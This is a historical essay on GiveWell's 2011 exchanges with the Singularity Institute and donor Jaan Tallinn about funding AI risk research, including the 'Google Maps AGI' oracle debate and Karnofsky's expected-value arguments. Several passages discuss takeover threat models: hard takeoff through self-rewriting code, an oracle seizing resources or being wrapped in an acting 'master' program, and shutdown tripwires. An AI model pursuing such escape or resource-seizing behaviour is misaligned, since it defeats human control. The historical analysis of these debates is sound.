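# GiveWell's 2011 conversations with Jaan Tallinn and the Singularity Institute on funding AI risk work

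## GiveWell, the Singularity Institute and their February 2011 interview

In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed staff of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small Californian nonprofit that worked on the dangers of very advanced AI. Karnofsky published his notes, and in May and June he discussed the same subject with one of the institute's donors, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. A year later Karnofsky built on both exchanges in "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute", a post explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. People still read these documents partly because Karnofsky went on to run Open Philanthropy, which became one of the largest funders of work on AI risk. The documents are also an early and fairly complete record of a funder trying to judge research whose results nobody could yet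 measure.

### GiveWell and the institute before the interview

From 2007 to 2011 GiveWell looked for existing charities to recommend to ordinary donors. It asked its first applicants for a convincing case for "proven, cost-effective, scalable impact", as its staff recalled in *Some history behind our shifting approach to research* (2012). A programme was proven if empirical evidence gave a donor good reason to expect it to improve lives, cost-effective if it did a lot of good per dollar, and scalable if more money would buy more of it. Few programmes passed, and most of those were in global health and nutrition, such as distributing insecticide-treated bed nets. GiveWell also wanted to know what a charity would do with additional donations, which its staff called the question of "room for more funding".

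A group that hoped to prevent a catastrophe that had never happened could not produce evidence of this kind, and at the time of the interview GiveWell had no other process for evaluating it. That changed in September 2011, when GiveWell announced GiveWell Labs, a programme open to any giving opportunity "no matter what form and what sector". GiveWell planned to spend about a quarter of its research time on the programme, and donors had committed at least $1 million to the opportunities it chose. According to an editor's note on Karnofsky's *Announcing GiveWell Labs* (2011), GiveWell Labs became Open Philanthropy, which now operates as Coefficient Giving.

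Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the institute in July 2000. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, they told the tax authorities that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". By 2010 its declared purpose was more cautious. It aimed to develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, foster a research community around it, and otherwise improve humanity's chances of surviving future technology. The institute ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, and found many of its recruits on LessWrong, a discussion site on rationality that Yudkowsky started in 2009.

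The Singularity Institute's staff expected that somebody would eventually build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in these exchanges means a machine at or far above human ability in every relevant intellectual task. They called such a machine a Friendly AI if its goals were compatible with what humans want, and they thought an unfriendly one could end human history. They considered the problem urgent because of the possibility of a hard takeoff, a jump to vastly superhuman AI so fast that people have no time to react. A program that can rewrite its own code might improve itself in this way, and afterwards nobody would be able to correct its goals. They therefore thought somebody had to work out how to make an AGI Friendly before anyone built one, and they called this research Friendliness theory.

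GiveWell's readers brought the institute to Karnofsky's attention. In *Singularity Summit*, a short GiveWell blog post from June 2010, he wrote that people had asked him several times what a donation to the institute was worth. He thought AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion, but he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for a donor to do good. He admitted that he knew the subject only from two blogs and from talking to Michael Vassar, the institute's president. He said he would attend that summer's Summit and was open to changing his mind in either direction.

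Readers pressed him in the comments, and by August he had explained his view at more length. He valued future generations, and he thought that a project able to cut the odds of a planet-wide catastrophe by one percent would deserve a lot of money. But he was bothered that the arguments for charities of this type sounded as if they would hold regardless of the facts about the particular proposal and people. Projects that expect some tangible result in the short or medium term seemed to him more accountable, because the people running them could use the results to correct their mistakes.

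One of the commenters, Jonah S., was meanwhile discussing a donation with the institute on LessWrong, and one of his conditions was a two-star rating from GiveWell. A representative replied that staff had already written to Karnofsky about an evaluation, but that GiveWell did not know how to evaluate work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) objectively. The representative added that the institute did not know either, at least not directly. Both organisations therefore knew about the difficulty half a year before their conversation.

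### What the institute told Karnofsky

Karnofsky spoke mainly with Jasen Murray, who ran the institute's fellows programme. Karnofsky wrote the conversation up as a dialogue between "GiveWell" and "SIAI", without recording who on the institute's side gave each answer.

He began by asking for a list of everything the institute was doing. Yudkowsky was turning his online essays on rationality into two books, and planned to attend an AGI conference at Google to make contacts for a future Friendly AI team. Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk were preparing material for the same conference. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get the group's ideas into academic journals, largely for prestige. Murray's fellows, who came to live and work with the group for a few months, were modelling Friendliness and thinking about why humanity has seen no sign of other civilisations. Vassar wanted to set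 up a "Persistent Problems Group", a panel of recognised experts who would make sense of the literature on confusing practical subjects such as diet. This project had no direct connection with AI. It was meant to help the public and to demonstrate that people can be skilled at making sense of the world.

Only part of this was research on the institute's central problem. Its representatives said one of the main theoretical questions was how to build something that keeps modifying its own source code while holding a constant overall goal. The rest was recruitment, publicity and reputation-building, which they openly described as groundwork for a team that did not yet exist.

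The institute spent only around $500,000 a year. The four full-time salaries in the notes add up to $226,000, the highest being Yudkowsky's at $80,000, and the fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month. Over the previous year the institute had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000, of which $250,000, between a third and a half, came from the investor Peter Thiel. Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, later emailed Karnofsky that gross receipts for 2009 were $631,794, and she expected the total for 2010 to be higher.

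Brandon Reinhart's *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), an outsider's study of the institute's tax filings, gives much the same picture. Reinhart found heavy reliance on a few large donors, a surplus in every year except 2008, and reserves too small to cover a year of spending. He also found a reported theft of $118,803 in 2009, which is absent from Karnofsky's notes. He still decided to donate, but thought donors should ask where the institute was "only limited by a lack of cash" and how they would ever verify the value of its core research.

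Karnofsky had already asked the first of those questions. The institute's side told him, "At the moment, we don't have immediate plans for more funding", but mentioned some possible uses. Vassar's panel needed money, though it might end up outside the institute, and they were thinking about better living and working space. They also liked to keep a slight surplus in case they found somebody worth hiring. A Friendly AI project could cost several million dollars a year if they ever had both the groundwork and the team for it.

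### "Hold" or "sell"

This answer settled the question of new donors for GiveWell, since the institute was not asking for any. Karnofsky then asked about existing donors. He used two terms from stock analysts, asking whether the institute was a "hold" (current donors should keep giving, but others shouldn't start) or a "sell" (no one should donate).

He conceded at the outset that unfriendly AI was an existential risk and that a Friendly AI, if someone could create it first, would be "astronomically beneficial". But he doubted whether the institute's work would bring that about. He said he gave little weight to his own intuitions because he knew so little about AI research, so he looked at how people better placed to judge behaved. The famous ones mostly seemed to ignore the institute's arguments, and the ones he knew personally disagreed with them along the same lines as he did. Plenty of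 impressive people spoke at the Summit, but few explicitly endorsed the institute's mission or its ability to carry it out.

So he asked for something he could judge. He saw little that was impressive, which he defined as "accomplishing something that many have tried to do but few have succeeded at". The institute had no patents or commercially viable inventions, and its publications were in philosophy, which he thought was of questionable relevance. He did not claim that the mission required any of these things. But he reasoned that the case for the institute rested on its staff having rare insight and rationality, and that people with those qualities ought to be able to turn them into achievements or affiliations that outsiders can recognise. He thought that trying to do so would also hold the staff accountable to something other than their own intuitions.

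The institute's representatives accepted most of this. They said his view was fair for an outsider, and they were pushing to publish in traditional journals and to gain more prestigious affiliations. They attributed their thin record partly to changes of direction. For example, Yudkowsky had been creating a programming language, Flare, that might have become impressive, but decided it was the wrong problem. The institute had launched Flare in 2001 and cancelled it in 2003, which left eight years before the interview to produce other results.

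The two sides disagreed about patents and products. The institute wanted Friendly AI to arrive before the unfriendly kind, and its representatives argued that publishing knowledge of general use for building AGI could therefore be dangerous and work directly against the mission. Karnofsky was sceptical. He said a team with unique insight into AGI should be able to produce something in a benign area along the way, such as speech recognition or translation software, which would bring in money and prestige and test the team. They did not resolve the disagreement, and the institute said it was still discussing the question internally.

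The secrecy argument is reasonable on the institute's premises, but if a group withholds its best work for safety's sake, donors and other outsiders cannot tell it apart from a group that has no such work. A reader commenting on LessWrong under *GiveWell.org interviews SIAI* found the secrecy understandable but complained that it left donors with no idea what their money did. Karnofsky's proposed test also has a weakness. As another LessWrong commenter later pointed out, if the way to make progress on an AI's goals is pure mathematics, then translation software is a long detour and success at it would reveal little. This objection does not apply to the broader request, because mathematicians can also produce work that other mathematicians admire.

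Some of the institute's supporters had told Karnofsky that he did not need to be convinced about the team, since even an infinitesimal chance of success would justify the cost. He rejected this as a Pascal's Mugging, the argument that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit is enough to justify a payment. The institute's side also rejected it, saying, "Others may invoke Pascal's Mugging on our behalf but we don't." Both sides therefore agreed that the institute had to be credible and its approach workable, but Karnofsky was "a pretty long way from sold" on either.

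An endorsement was the only thing that seemed likely to sway Karnofsky soon. When he remarked on how few people backed the institute, its representatives named Thiel and Tallinn as the two most impressive backers. They said Tallinn had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas, had found none, and had become a donor. Karnofsky knew about Thiel but had not heard about Tallinn. He said that a conversation with Tallinn might push him toward changing his mind, and by the end of the interview he had decided that this was his best next step.

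### Whether Murray could speak for the institute

Some readers thought the institute had chosen a poor spokesman. In the discussion under *GiveWell.org interviews SIAI*, one found the interviewee unprepared, and another was disappointed that the institute had no definite plan for more money. A third defended the answer about funding, arguing that a research group needs money on hand to hire the right people when they turn up and cannot scale up as a health programme can. Someone replied that this may well be true, but that the institute should then say whom it would hire and what its earlier fellows had accomplished.

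A sharper dispute broke out at the end of 2011, in a LessWrong thread on the institute's winter fundraiser. Louie Helm, who had announced the previous winter's fundraiser on the institute's blog, wrote that it was "a complete lie" to call this an interview with the institute. Helm said that Murray ran a student programme and knew nothing about funding needs, and that Karnofsky might as well have interviewed a random boy scout about the finances of the Boy Scouts of America. Helm also believed that Karnofsky had picked Murray himself, and that nobody in the leadership had seen the notes before publication.

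Karnofsky replied that he had emailed Vassar to ask whom he should meet, and Vassar had set him up with Murray. Justin Shovelain and a donor to the institute were also there, and perhaps one or two others. Afterwards Karnofsky sent the notes to Murray, who commented on them and asked him to run them past Willey and Vassar. Both sent corrections, which he incorporated. He offered to hold a new conversation about funding and to post new notes. Helm thanked him and said that he had been "uninformed about all those details".

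Karnofsky was right on the facts. The president chose the spokesman, and both the president and the chief operating officer corrected the text. They left in the sentence about having no immediate plans for more funding, so it is fair to treat it as the institute's position in early 2011 rather than a junior employee's slip.

Helm was still partly right. In some of his marginal comments on Karnofsky's notes, Murray was guessing at his colleagues' plans. He described Vassar's panel "as I understood it" and wrote that he assumed AI safety was also a significant goal of the academic outreach. The review was not very thorough either, since the published text still misspells both Tallinn's and Salamon's names. The answer on funding also soon became outdated. Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, said in the same thread that Murray's answers had represented the institute's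 positions poorly and that it had since published a strategic plan. In a January 2012 comment on the old GiveWell blog post, Karnofsky wrote that representatives now implied they could use more money but had shown no interest in spelling out how.

Karnofsky's own criticisms depend much less on Murray. He drew them from the institute's public record and from the reactions of people he trusted. A better-briefed spokesman could have disputed how much weight they deserved, but the institute would still have lacked patents and well-known papers.

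### How and when the notes became public

GiveWell published conversations because more and more of its information came from them, and it wanted readers to be able to see why it believed what it did. According to GiveWell's *Sharing notes from conversations* (October 2012), staff at first wrote up useful conversations and then asked the other person for permission to publish. They never aimed for a word-for-word record, and they always let the person edit the text. But they were inconsistent about mentioning publication beforehand, and a couple of people complained that they had spoken frankly and now felt ambushed.

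By October 2012, GiveWell's standard procedure was to ask for consent by email before the call, usually while fixing a time. Staff promised to send the notes for review and to make any changes and keep anything confidential at the speaker's request. The speaker could still refuse publication. Staff also asked to record the call for internal use, and one employee wrote up the notes. GiveWell did not say when it adopted this procedure, so it does not prove that Karnofsky asked for Murray's consent in advance. The institute certainly reviewed the notes afterwards, because both the notes and Karnofsky's later account describe the review.

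The notes are reliable on what the institute was willing to have published under its name, but less reliable on what people said in the interview, because Karnofsky worked some of the corrections from this review directly into the text and left only the rest as comments.

Coefficient Giving's website lists the notes as Karnofsky (2015), *Jasen Murray and Others, Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence*, dated 1 February 2015, about four years too late. Timelines cites a message in which Karnofsky posted them to GiveWell's mailing list on 30 April 2011. A LessWrong post from 7 May 2011 supports this, since it links to the discussion of the interview. The notes had been public for ten days when Karnofsky and Tallinn spoke by phone on 10 May. In the transcript that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited together, Karnofsky's first question is whether the institute had produced any papers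 or tools likely to help make AI friendly.

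## The exchange between Karnofsky and Tallinn, May to June 2011

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer with a background in physics, co-founded Skype in 2003 and sold his shares after eBay bought the company in 2005. In 2007 he came across an online essay in which Yudkowsky predicted that superhuman AI would end human civilisation. According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* (2018), Tallinn then wrote a program to collect Yudkowsky's writings from the internet and spent most of a year reading them. After a four-hour meeting with Yudkowsky he wrote the institute a cheque for $5,000, and by 2018 he had given it over $600,000 more.

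Karnofsky had hoped in February that Tallinn might change his mind. He was also starting to put more effort into the subject, mostly in his own time, as he recalled in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016). He and Tallinn spoke by phone once, on 10 May, and then argued by email until 24 June.

### The phone call

Dario Amodei, who has a doctorate in biophysics and now runs the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. Karnofsky opened by asking about papers and tools. Tallinn said he knew little about the institute's research, and that its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem. He wanted to see more tools, such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AGI down if it behaved in ways its makers did not expect. He admitted that it was hard to judge the value of such tools so long before anyone needed them.

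Karnofsky said that this was exactly his issue, and that it seemed to him "a bit like trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use". Tallinn replied that he put the probability of "us dying from an AGI disaster in double digits", and that this gave him the mindset of someone with a terminal disease, who will try things even if the timing isn't ideal. He used the same comparison to reject Karnofsky's request for commercial products, arguing that nobody demands that a cure for a fatal illness also be useful in some other field. The comparison explains his urgency, but it doesn't really answer Karnofsky's objection, because urgency doesn't help if it is too early for the work to succeed.

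Tallinn said that tools were clearly more valuable than awareness. Karnofsky asked whether this particular team could build any, and Tallinn said he would like to see them try. He thought the obvious use for more money was to scale up the search for answers, but the institute seemed to "have enough funding for what they're doing now". This matched what the institute had told Karnofsky in February. Tallinn was one of its main donors, and he edited the transcript himself. As a lifelong programmer, he vouched that the team were very intelligent and immersed in the right problems, but he did not endorse any result they had produced.

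Karnofsky then introduced an argument that he kept returning to for the next six weeks. He expected that in any field, people working with computers would surpass unaided humans before a computer did so alone. Such teams might develop far better ways of thinking about AGI, or one of them might gain control of an extremely powerful technology. Either event would make the institute's work "moot", his word for research that later events or better tools make useless. Tallinn agreed that this could happen but still put the probability of a hard takeoff this century in double digits. He suggested that they meet for a day to go through the evidence behind their estimates.

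Amodei thought that a company such as Google or Facebook might, within a few years, change everyone's idea of what intelligent systems are like. When Tallinn compared the institute's task to defusing a bomb, Amodei said he was concerned that this whole framework might be "completely off". He thought "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were such vague concepts that they most likely "just won't apply at all to what actually happens". In his view, there might be no bomb, or it might look very different from what they imagined, and the actions they associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off. Karnofsky was more willing to assume there was a bomb, but thought that people who know nothing about bombs can't do much for a bomb squad that might not be coming.

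Tallinn answered that intelligence had obviously been explosive in the past, given what humans had done to the planet in 100,000 years. He concluded that anyone who said the institute's activities could not be useful bore the burden of proof, but Karnofsky never accepted this.

### Three kinds of oracle

Late in the call, Karnofsky brought up Oracle AI, an AI that only answers questions. He said that if a computer can work out what the world would look like after various actions, its designers can have it report the results instead of acting on them. Tallinn worried that a powerful enough machine might convert the whole planet into computing hardware to produce or check an answer. He thought this kind of side effect would be especially hard to rule out in a program that can rewrite its own code. Karnofsky replied that the institute's case now needed the additional assumption that there would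 be a hard takeoff and that it would come from a program that rewrites itself.

In his first email, on 12 May, Karnofsky pointed out that computers had overtaken people at arithmetic practically overnight without ever rewriting their own code. If people came to understand prediction equally well, they could program that too. Tallinn thanked him for a scenario he "hadn't even considered", and the next day he divided it into three cases:

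- A weak oracle cannot predict what changes to its own code and hardware would do. Tallinn thought such a machine was not really more powerful than its makers, so there would be no takeoff.
- A self-improving oracle can predict the effect of such changes, and makes them to gain more power. This is the classic hard takeoff.
- A restrained oracle could find ways to improve itself, but for some reason doesn't use them.

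Tallinn at first assumed that a restrained oracle would need special protective mechanisms. Karnofsky thought it would need none, because he pictured a two-line program that would calculate a prediction from the data and a hypothetical action, then print it. Tallinn accepted the correction but considered the arrangement unstable, because anyone could connect the oracle to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries it for the best next action and carries that action out. His example was a program that repeatedly queries the oracle for which data to send over the internet to minimise atmospheric oxygen.

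Karnofsky agreed that a restrained oracle would be enormously dangerous. But he was more afraid of a person using it to take over the world, and he thought Friendliness research would hardly affect that. Tallinn conceded that the research would not help much once such an oracle existed, but he thought it could help earlier by making somebody more likely to build a Friendly AI first.

They also disagreed about whether the first oracle would be built through self-improvement or directly. Tallinn expected self-improvement, arguing that a superintelligent program is easier to build with the help of its own early versions. Karnofsky replied that a program can teach itself chess by trial and error because its makers can simulate the game perfectly, but nobody can simulate the whole world to let a program learn general intelligence the same way. So he expected that people would first have to understand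 general intelligence, and that anyone who did could build the oracle directly.

### The Google Maps AGI

On 15 May Karnofsky compared his oracle to Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user. Three days later he wrote the idea out as a few lines of pseudocode, a sketch of a program in simplified code. In their emails Karnofsky and Tallinn called it the Google Maps AGI, or GMAGI. It works as follows:

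1. The program turns the user's request into a utility function, a rule that scores any outcome by how well it meets the request.
2. It takes each possible action in turn, and a prediction function calculates the outcome from a fixed set of data.
3. The utility function scores that outcome, and the program keeps the action if the score is the highest so far.
4. When no actions are left, the program reports the best one and displays its likely consequences at different times and under different assumptions.

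The user can then add a constraint and run the program again. The code does not carry out any actions. Karnofsky said that only the prediction function had to go beyond what people and computers could already do, and he imagined it as the human method of prediction running on better hardware. He asked Tallinn which functions worried him.

Some of the other lines are harder than Karnofsky allowed. For example, the program goes through every possible action, but with ten options at each step, there are 10^20 possible twenty-step plans. A practical version would need a way to choose which plans to examine, which the sketch doesn't include. A commenter on the LessWrong post *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* (2011) similarly argued that the space of possible designs is too big for a pure predictor.

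Turning a request into a scoring rule is also difficult. Tallinn had sent Karnofsky a LessWrong essay on "the hidden complexity of wishes", the problem that any request to a powerful machine leaves out most of what the person cares about. Karnofsky thought this applied to a machine that acts on the request, but not to one that only reports the predicted consequences, because the user can look at them and change the request. This is a good answer as long as the user can understand the report and it covers everything that matters.

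### Tallinn's objections to it

Tallinn replied on 25 May that he was "definitely concerned" about the prediction function. He had already argued that a program with no stated goal may still have implicit ones, since an oracle might in effect maximise the probability that its answer is true, and most AI systems contain subroutines that maximise something. As a test, he proposed asking the oracle a very hard question, such as whether a given program will ever halt. Its designers would have to explain what guarantees that the search for an answer has no harmful side effects, especially if the machine knows the laws of physics better than they do.

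Karnofsky called this a reasonable test for someone worried that their oracle is unsafe, but did not take it. On 22 June Tallinn complained that the function had become "a rug" under which they were sweeping every potential problem. Karnofsky replied later that day that prediction is just calculation. He argued that people estimate what an action would do without performing it, and that computers already evaluate complex formulas without interfering in the world. That is true of any formula people know how to write down, but nobody knew how to write one for this function.

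Tallinn returned to the master program, asking whether it would be trivial to turn the Google Maps AGI into something that acts. Karnofsky answered "probably though not definitely" and based his argument on the owner's motives instead. He argued that a greedy owner would ask for superweapons straight away and would least of all want to let the machine act on its own, particularly after reading the institute's warnings. Karnofsky added that in the owner's place, he would not trust a theory of Friendliness enough to do so either, even if others had checked it thoroughly.

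Tallinn's other main objection was that developers would use an early AGI as a programmer. Software teams always want more programming talent, and he expected AGI to come from a long, iterative project rather than from somebody typing in a finished algorithm. The machine would not have to rewrite itself, because it could write another AGI. Karnofsky thought teams would use an early AGI only in clearly safe ways, such as asking it for improvements and reviewing them. One LessWrong commenter doubted that people could recognise an unsafe improvement.

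Karnofsky also questioned whether such a machine could improve itself at all. He argued that evolution had developed the human way of predicting through millions of years of trial and error in the real world, and that the machine would have no such opportunity. Tallinn answered that human cognition is recent, that evolution had to build it from unsuitable materials, and that evolution selected for the survival of genes rather than for clear thinking. In the end Karnofsky gave a substantial probability to both possibilities.

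Tallinn suspected for a while that the Google Maps AGI seemed safe to Karnofsky only because he was picturing a narrow AI, superhuman in some fields but below human level in others, such as programming. Karnofsky denied this, and on 21 June Tallinn agreed to assume a machine better than the best human teams at every intellectual task, including programming. The assumption helped Tallinn's case more than Karnofsky's, because such a machine could certainly write the master program or design another AGI if asked.

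Tallinn gave at least a 10% probability to AGI within two decades, and Karnofsky found that reasonable. By calling AGI far off, Karnofsky meant that many powerful narrow AIs would come first, even if that took only a few years. A "philosopher AI", for example, might quickly redo everything the Singularity Institute had done. He argued more generally that people who try to produce knowledge that won't be useful until very far in the future are probably wasting their time, because by then somebody will have a much more efficient tool for producing it. Tallinn replied that Karnofsky couldn't simply postulate such a tool, any more than he could postulate an asteroid hitting the earth that afternoon.

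### Four conditions and two probabilities

On 22 June Tallinn accepted that a Google Maps AGI was possible, but said Karnofsky would have to show four things to use it as an argument against the institute's work. Karnofsky answered the same day.

| What Karnofsky had to show | His answer |
|---|---|
| The first AGI is overwhelmingly likely to be a Google Maps AGI | Yes. Nearly all software already makes suggestions to people, who let it act only once they are very confident that this is safe |
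| People are very unlikely to use it, deliberately or by accident, to create another kind of AGI | The two of them had different intuitions. People would hold back if it was unsafe, and the machine would be useful enough without it |
| The prediction function has no side effects | To compare actions, a computer must be able to estimate their consequences without performing them, as people do |
| No significant part of the institute's current work would apply to it | Agreed |

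The answer about existing software was too confident even for 2011. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, people wrongly trusted a trading firm's software to act. According to Popular Science, the software helped sell thousands of futures contracts with a key variable missing from its algorithm.

Two days later Tallinn restated Karnofsky's position as he understood it. Barring disasters, Karnofsky was at least 99% sure that the first AGI would be a Google Maps AGI, *and* that it would have no side effects, *and* that nobody would use it to create an AGI of another kind. Tallinn put the probability of all three at less than 10%, because the combination contained "too many ANDs", and probably less than 1% after considering the other evidence.

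Karnofsky said this was not exactly his view, though close enough for the time being. He corrected it in his last long email. He thought the most likely outcome was that narrow AI would make the institute's work moot, perhaps by contributing to Friendliness research. Another "very strong possibility" was that they had the whole framework wrong and that these conversations would look silly in fifty years. The Google Maps AGI accounted for most of the remaining cases, which he considered a relatively small share of the total.

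### Who had too many ANDs?

Tallinn's heuristic is mathematically sound. Neither he nor Karnofsky gave a probability for any single condition, so the figures here are only illustrations. If three independent conditions are each 80% likely, the probability that all three hold is about 51%. To be 99% sure of all three, a person would have to be about 99.7% sure of each, which is hard to justify for predictions about a machine nobody knows how to build.

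However, the heuristic alone does not produce probabilities as low as Tallinn's. If the three conditions are independent and equally likely, a joint probability of 10% means about 46% for each, and 1% means about 22%. Even if they are not equally likely, a joint probability below 10% requires at least one independent condition to be less likely than not. But the conditions are probably not independent. Developers cautious enough to build an oracle first would probably also be more cautious about what they did with it, which makes the combination likelier than simple multiplication suggests.

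Karnofsky applied the same reasoning to the institute, whose usefulness seemed to him to require "a large number of questionable things". At least five appear in his emails: no narrow AI overtakes the institute's research first, AGI arrives in a hard takeoff, it does so by rewriting its own code, it acts rather than just reporting information, and the people who build it use the institute's theory. If each has a 50% chance, again purely as an illustration, the chance that all five hold is about 3%.

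He also noted that any prediction can be rephrased as a long conjunction. The LessWrong post *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* (November 2011) quoted this remark and illustrated it with a woman called Mary who may go shopping. The trip sounds likely when described as something she will do if she is hungry, or thirsty, or needs a coffee machine. It sounds less likely when described as something she will do only if she has money, and needs something, and the shop is open. The post argued that the institute's supporters listed many routes to disaster but neglected the assumptions that all the routes share. A commenter replied that any such claim can be written in either form, so the choice between them is false. This seems right, which means that neither side could settle the matter by counting the conditions joined by "and". They would have had to estimate the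 probability of each condition, as Tallinn proposed doing if the discussion continued.

### What they thought they disagreed about

Karnofsky attributed their differences partly to philosophical questions of how to quantify uncertainty, handle conjunctions and act on low probabilities, and partly to different guesses about how people would use an AI. He concluded that computer science had little to do with them. Tallinn doubted that this analysis was worth much. He had deliberately left many of Karnofsky's points unanswered to keep the discussion focused, and he thought their disagreement about the probability of the Google Maps AGI alone explained why they valued the institute so differently.

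On this last point Tallinn was probably wrong. If, for illustration, Karnofsky assigned 60% to narrow AI making the institute's work moot, 30% to the framework being wrong, 8% to a safe Google Maps AGI, and 2% to a future in which the work matters, then convincing him that a safe Google Maps AGI was impossible would have raised the 2% to 10% at most. Whether a 10% chance of working on the right problem justifies a donation depends on how one treats low probabilities, which is the sort of philosophical question Karnofsky had in mind. But his diagnosis was also incomplete, because they never resolved whether a predictor of human ability can run without side effects, which is a question about computers.

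The disagreement was also newer to Karnofsky than his emails suggest. He later said that he did not consider it important until about the middle of 2011. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) made the Google Maps idea one of its main objections.

Karnofsky and Tallinn published the exchange that summer, and the first readers on LessWrong were divided. One, who was helping the institute with its organisation, praised Karnofsky's rigour and said that groups working on existential risk had to become more transparent and make their case more clearly. Another thought the two men would keep talking past each other until somebody stated the Friendly AI problem formally.

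One commenter wrote that an oracle that predicts the consequences of giving each possible answer, then gives the answer with the best consequences, is no longer a predictor but "a full-blown consequentialist agent". Karnofsky's pseudocode avoids this if the program scores only what would happen if the user carried out a plan. If the program also takes into account how people will react to the report, it becomes such an agent, because it then chooses its words for their effect on the world.

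Other readers took up Karnofsky's argument about timing. One explained it as meaning that advanced narrow AI might make the institute's problem so much easier that it was hardly worth working on yet. Another thought it very unlikely that a Google Maps AGI would have a ready-made method for every question, and said that limiting the new code it wrote for itself seemed like exactly the institute's kind of research. The same reader also found it a very strong point that a narrow philosophy AI might outdo the institute, and in the end said they had "some updating to do" but didn't know in which direction.

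## Karnofsky's published case against funding the institute, 2011 to 2012

In February 2011 Karnofsky rejected the argument that even an infinitesimal chance of success would justify a donation to the institute, but he didn't explain what was wrong with it. He did so that August in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He was writing mainly against people who ranked health charities by rough calculations, but he also had in mind those who thought charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best because "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough.

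### Why a rough estimate should shrink

The expected value of a donation is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Karnofsky accepted the goal of maximising expected value but objected to calculating it from guesses and then taking the answer literally. A donor who does that has no reason to prefer a solid estimate to a wild one, and charities have no reason to disclose how well they are doing.

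Karnofsky's simplest example is a choice between a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate gets the same result by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer at the site's average score, which was 3.66 at the time. This gives a rating of about 3.97 for three 5-star reviews and about 4.70 for 200 reviews averaging 4.75.

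Charities don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky asked Amodei to work out the mathematics for a more general case. The donor starts with a prior, a belief about how much good such actions usually do. Suppose the prior is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and variance s². Somebody then offers an estimate x, whose error is also normally distributed, with variance e². After taking both into account, the donor should expect a value of

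(m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

This formula averages the prior and the estimate, giving less weight to whichever is less certain. Karnofsky set m to 0 and s to 1, so 0 is the value of an average action and other values are measured in standard deviations from it. The formula then simplifies to x/(e² + 1).

| Estimate (x) | Error (e) | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | about 0.1 |
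| 100 | 100 | about 0.01 |

Karnofsky assumed that the error in a very rough estimate is about as large as the estimate itself, since the true value could easily be zero or twice as high. An estimate of x then has an adjusted value of x/(x² + 1), which peaks at 0.5 when x is 1. Above that point, a poorly supported claim should count for less as the claimed benefit grows.

People who assume that such a claim is 99.99% likely to be worthless still value it at 0.0001x, which grows without limit as the claimed value x increases. Many of them think they are being cautious, but they would value a claim of a million at 100, while Karnofsky's formula gives about a millionth.

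Karnofsky's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, published by GiveWell in November, extended the model. If several independent estimates of the same charity agree, their combined error is smaller, so the donor can believe a higher figure. The adjusted value can reach 1 with four equally rough estimates and 5 with a hundred. Karnofsky used this to defend GiveWell's habit of checking a charity's claims from as many unrelated angles as possible.

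### Shulman's objection

Carl Shulman, one of the institute's researchers in the February interview, replied in the comments that the result depended on an absurd prior. In a normal distribution, only one charity in tens of thousands is more than four standard deviations above the median, and only one in hundreds of billions is more than seven. Somebody who held this prior, he said, could never believe that a charity was 100 times as good as one at the 90th percentile, because a hoax or a systematic error would seem more likely whatever the evidence. But Shulman thought such successes had happened repeatedly in the 20th century, and he mentioned smallpox vaccination and Norman Borlaug's work on the Green Revolution.

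Shulman also derived what he called a "Charity Doomsday Argument". For a few million dollars a year over a couple of decades, astronomers had found and checked 90% of the asteroids big enough to cause a mass extinction. If humanity has a long and populous future, that money did an immense amount of good per dollar. The prior all but rules out such a good use of money, so anyone who accepts the prior must conclude that humanity has no such future. Shulman found it implausible that intuitions about charity could prove this without empirical research.

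Karnofsky agreed that nobody should hold a normal prior over something like lives saved. He thought a log-normal prior, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, was "quite defensible". He believed the broad conclusion would hold under most power-law priors, which allow for even more extreme successes, though he admitted he hadn't proved it. Shulman had already said a log-normal prior had the same problem to a lesser degree. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the charity recommender Giving What We Can, agreed that its upper tail was still too thin.

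Ord also questioned whether the error should grow as fast as the estimate, and suggested the square root of the estimate as one alternative. An estimate of x would then have an adjusted value of x/(x + 1), which rises towards 1 and never falls. Karnofsky answered that the error has to grow in proportion to the estimate to keep the chance that the true value is zero constant, which seemed right to him for rough calculations.

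Shulman was right about the prior, and Karnofsky more or less conceded the point. The advice to discount rough estimates doesn't depend on a normal prior, and Ord said his own organisation already discounted them informally. The stronger claim, that bigger promises deserve less weight, depends on assumptions that Karnofsky defended mostly by saying the results matched his intuitions.

That matters for the institute because its supporters were making about the biggest promise possible. Nick Beckstead, another philosopher, doubted that the model could show that work on extinction was worse than work on health in poor countries. Karnofsky replied that people had often used rough calculations to claim enormous value for projects, and few of those projects had worked out, so he would also be sceptical of a "1% chance of saving the world". A donor can accept this argument from track records without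 accepting the formula.

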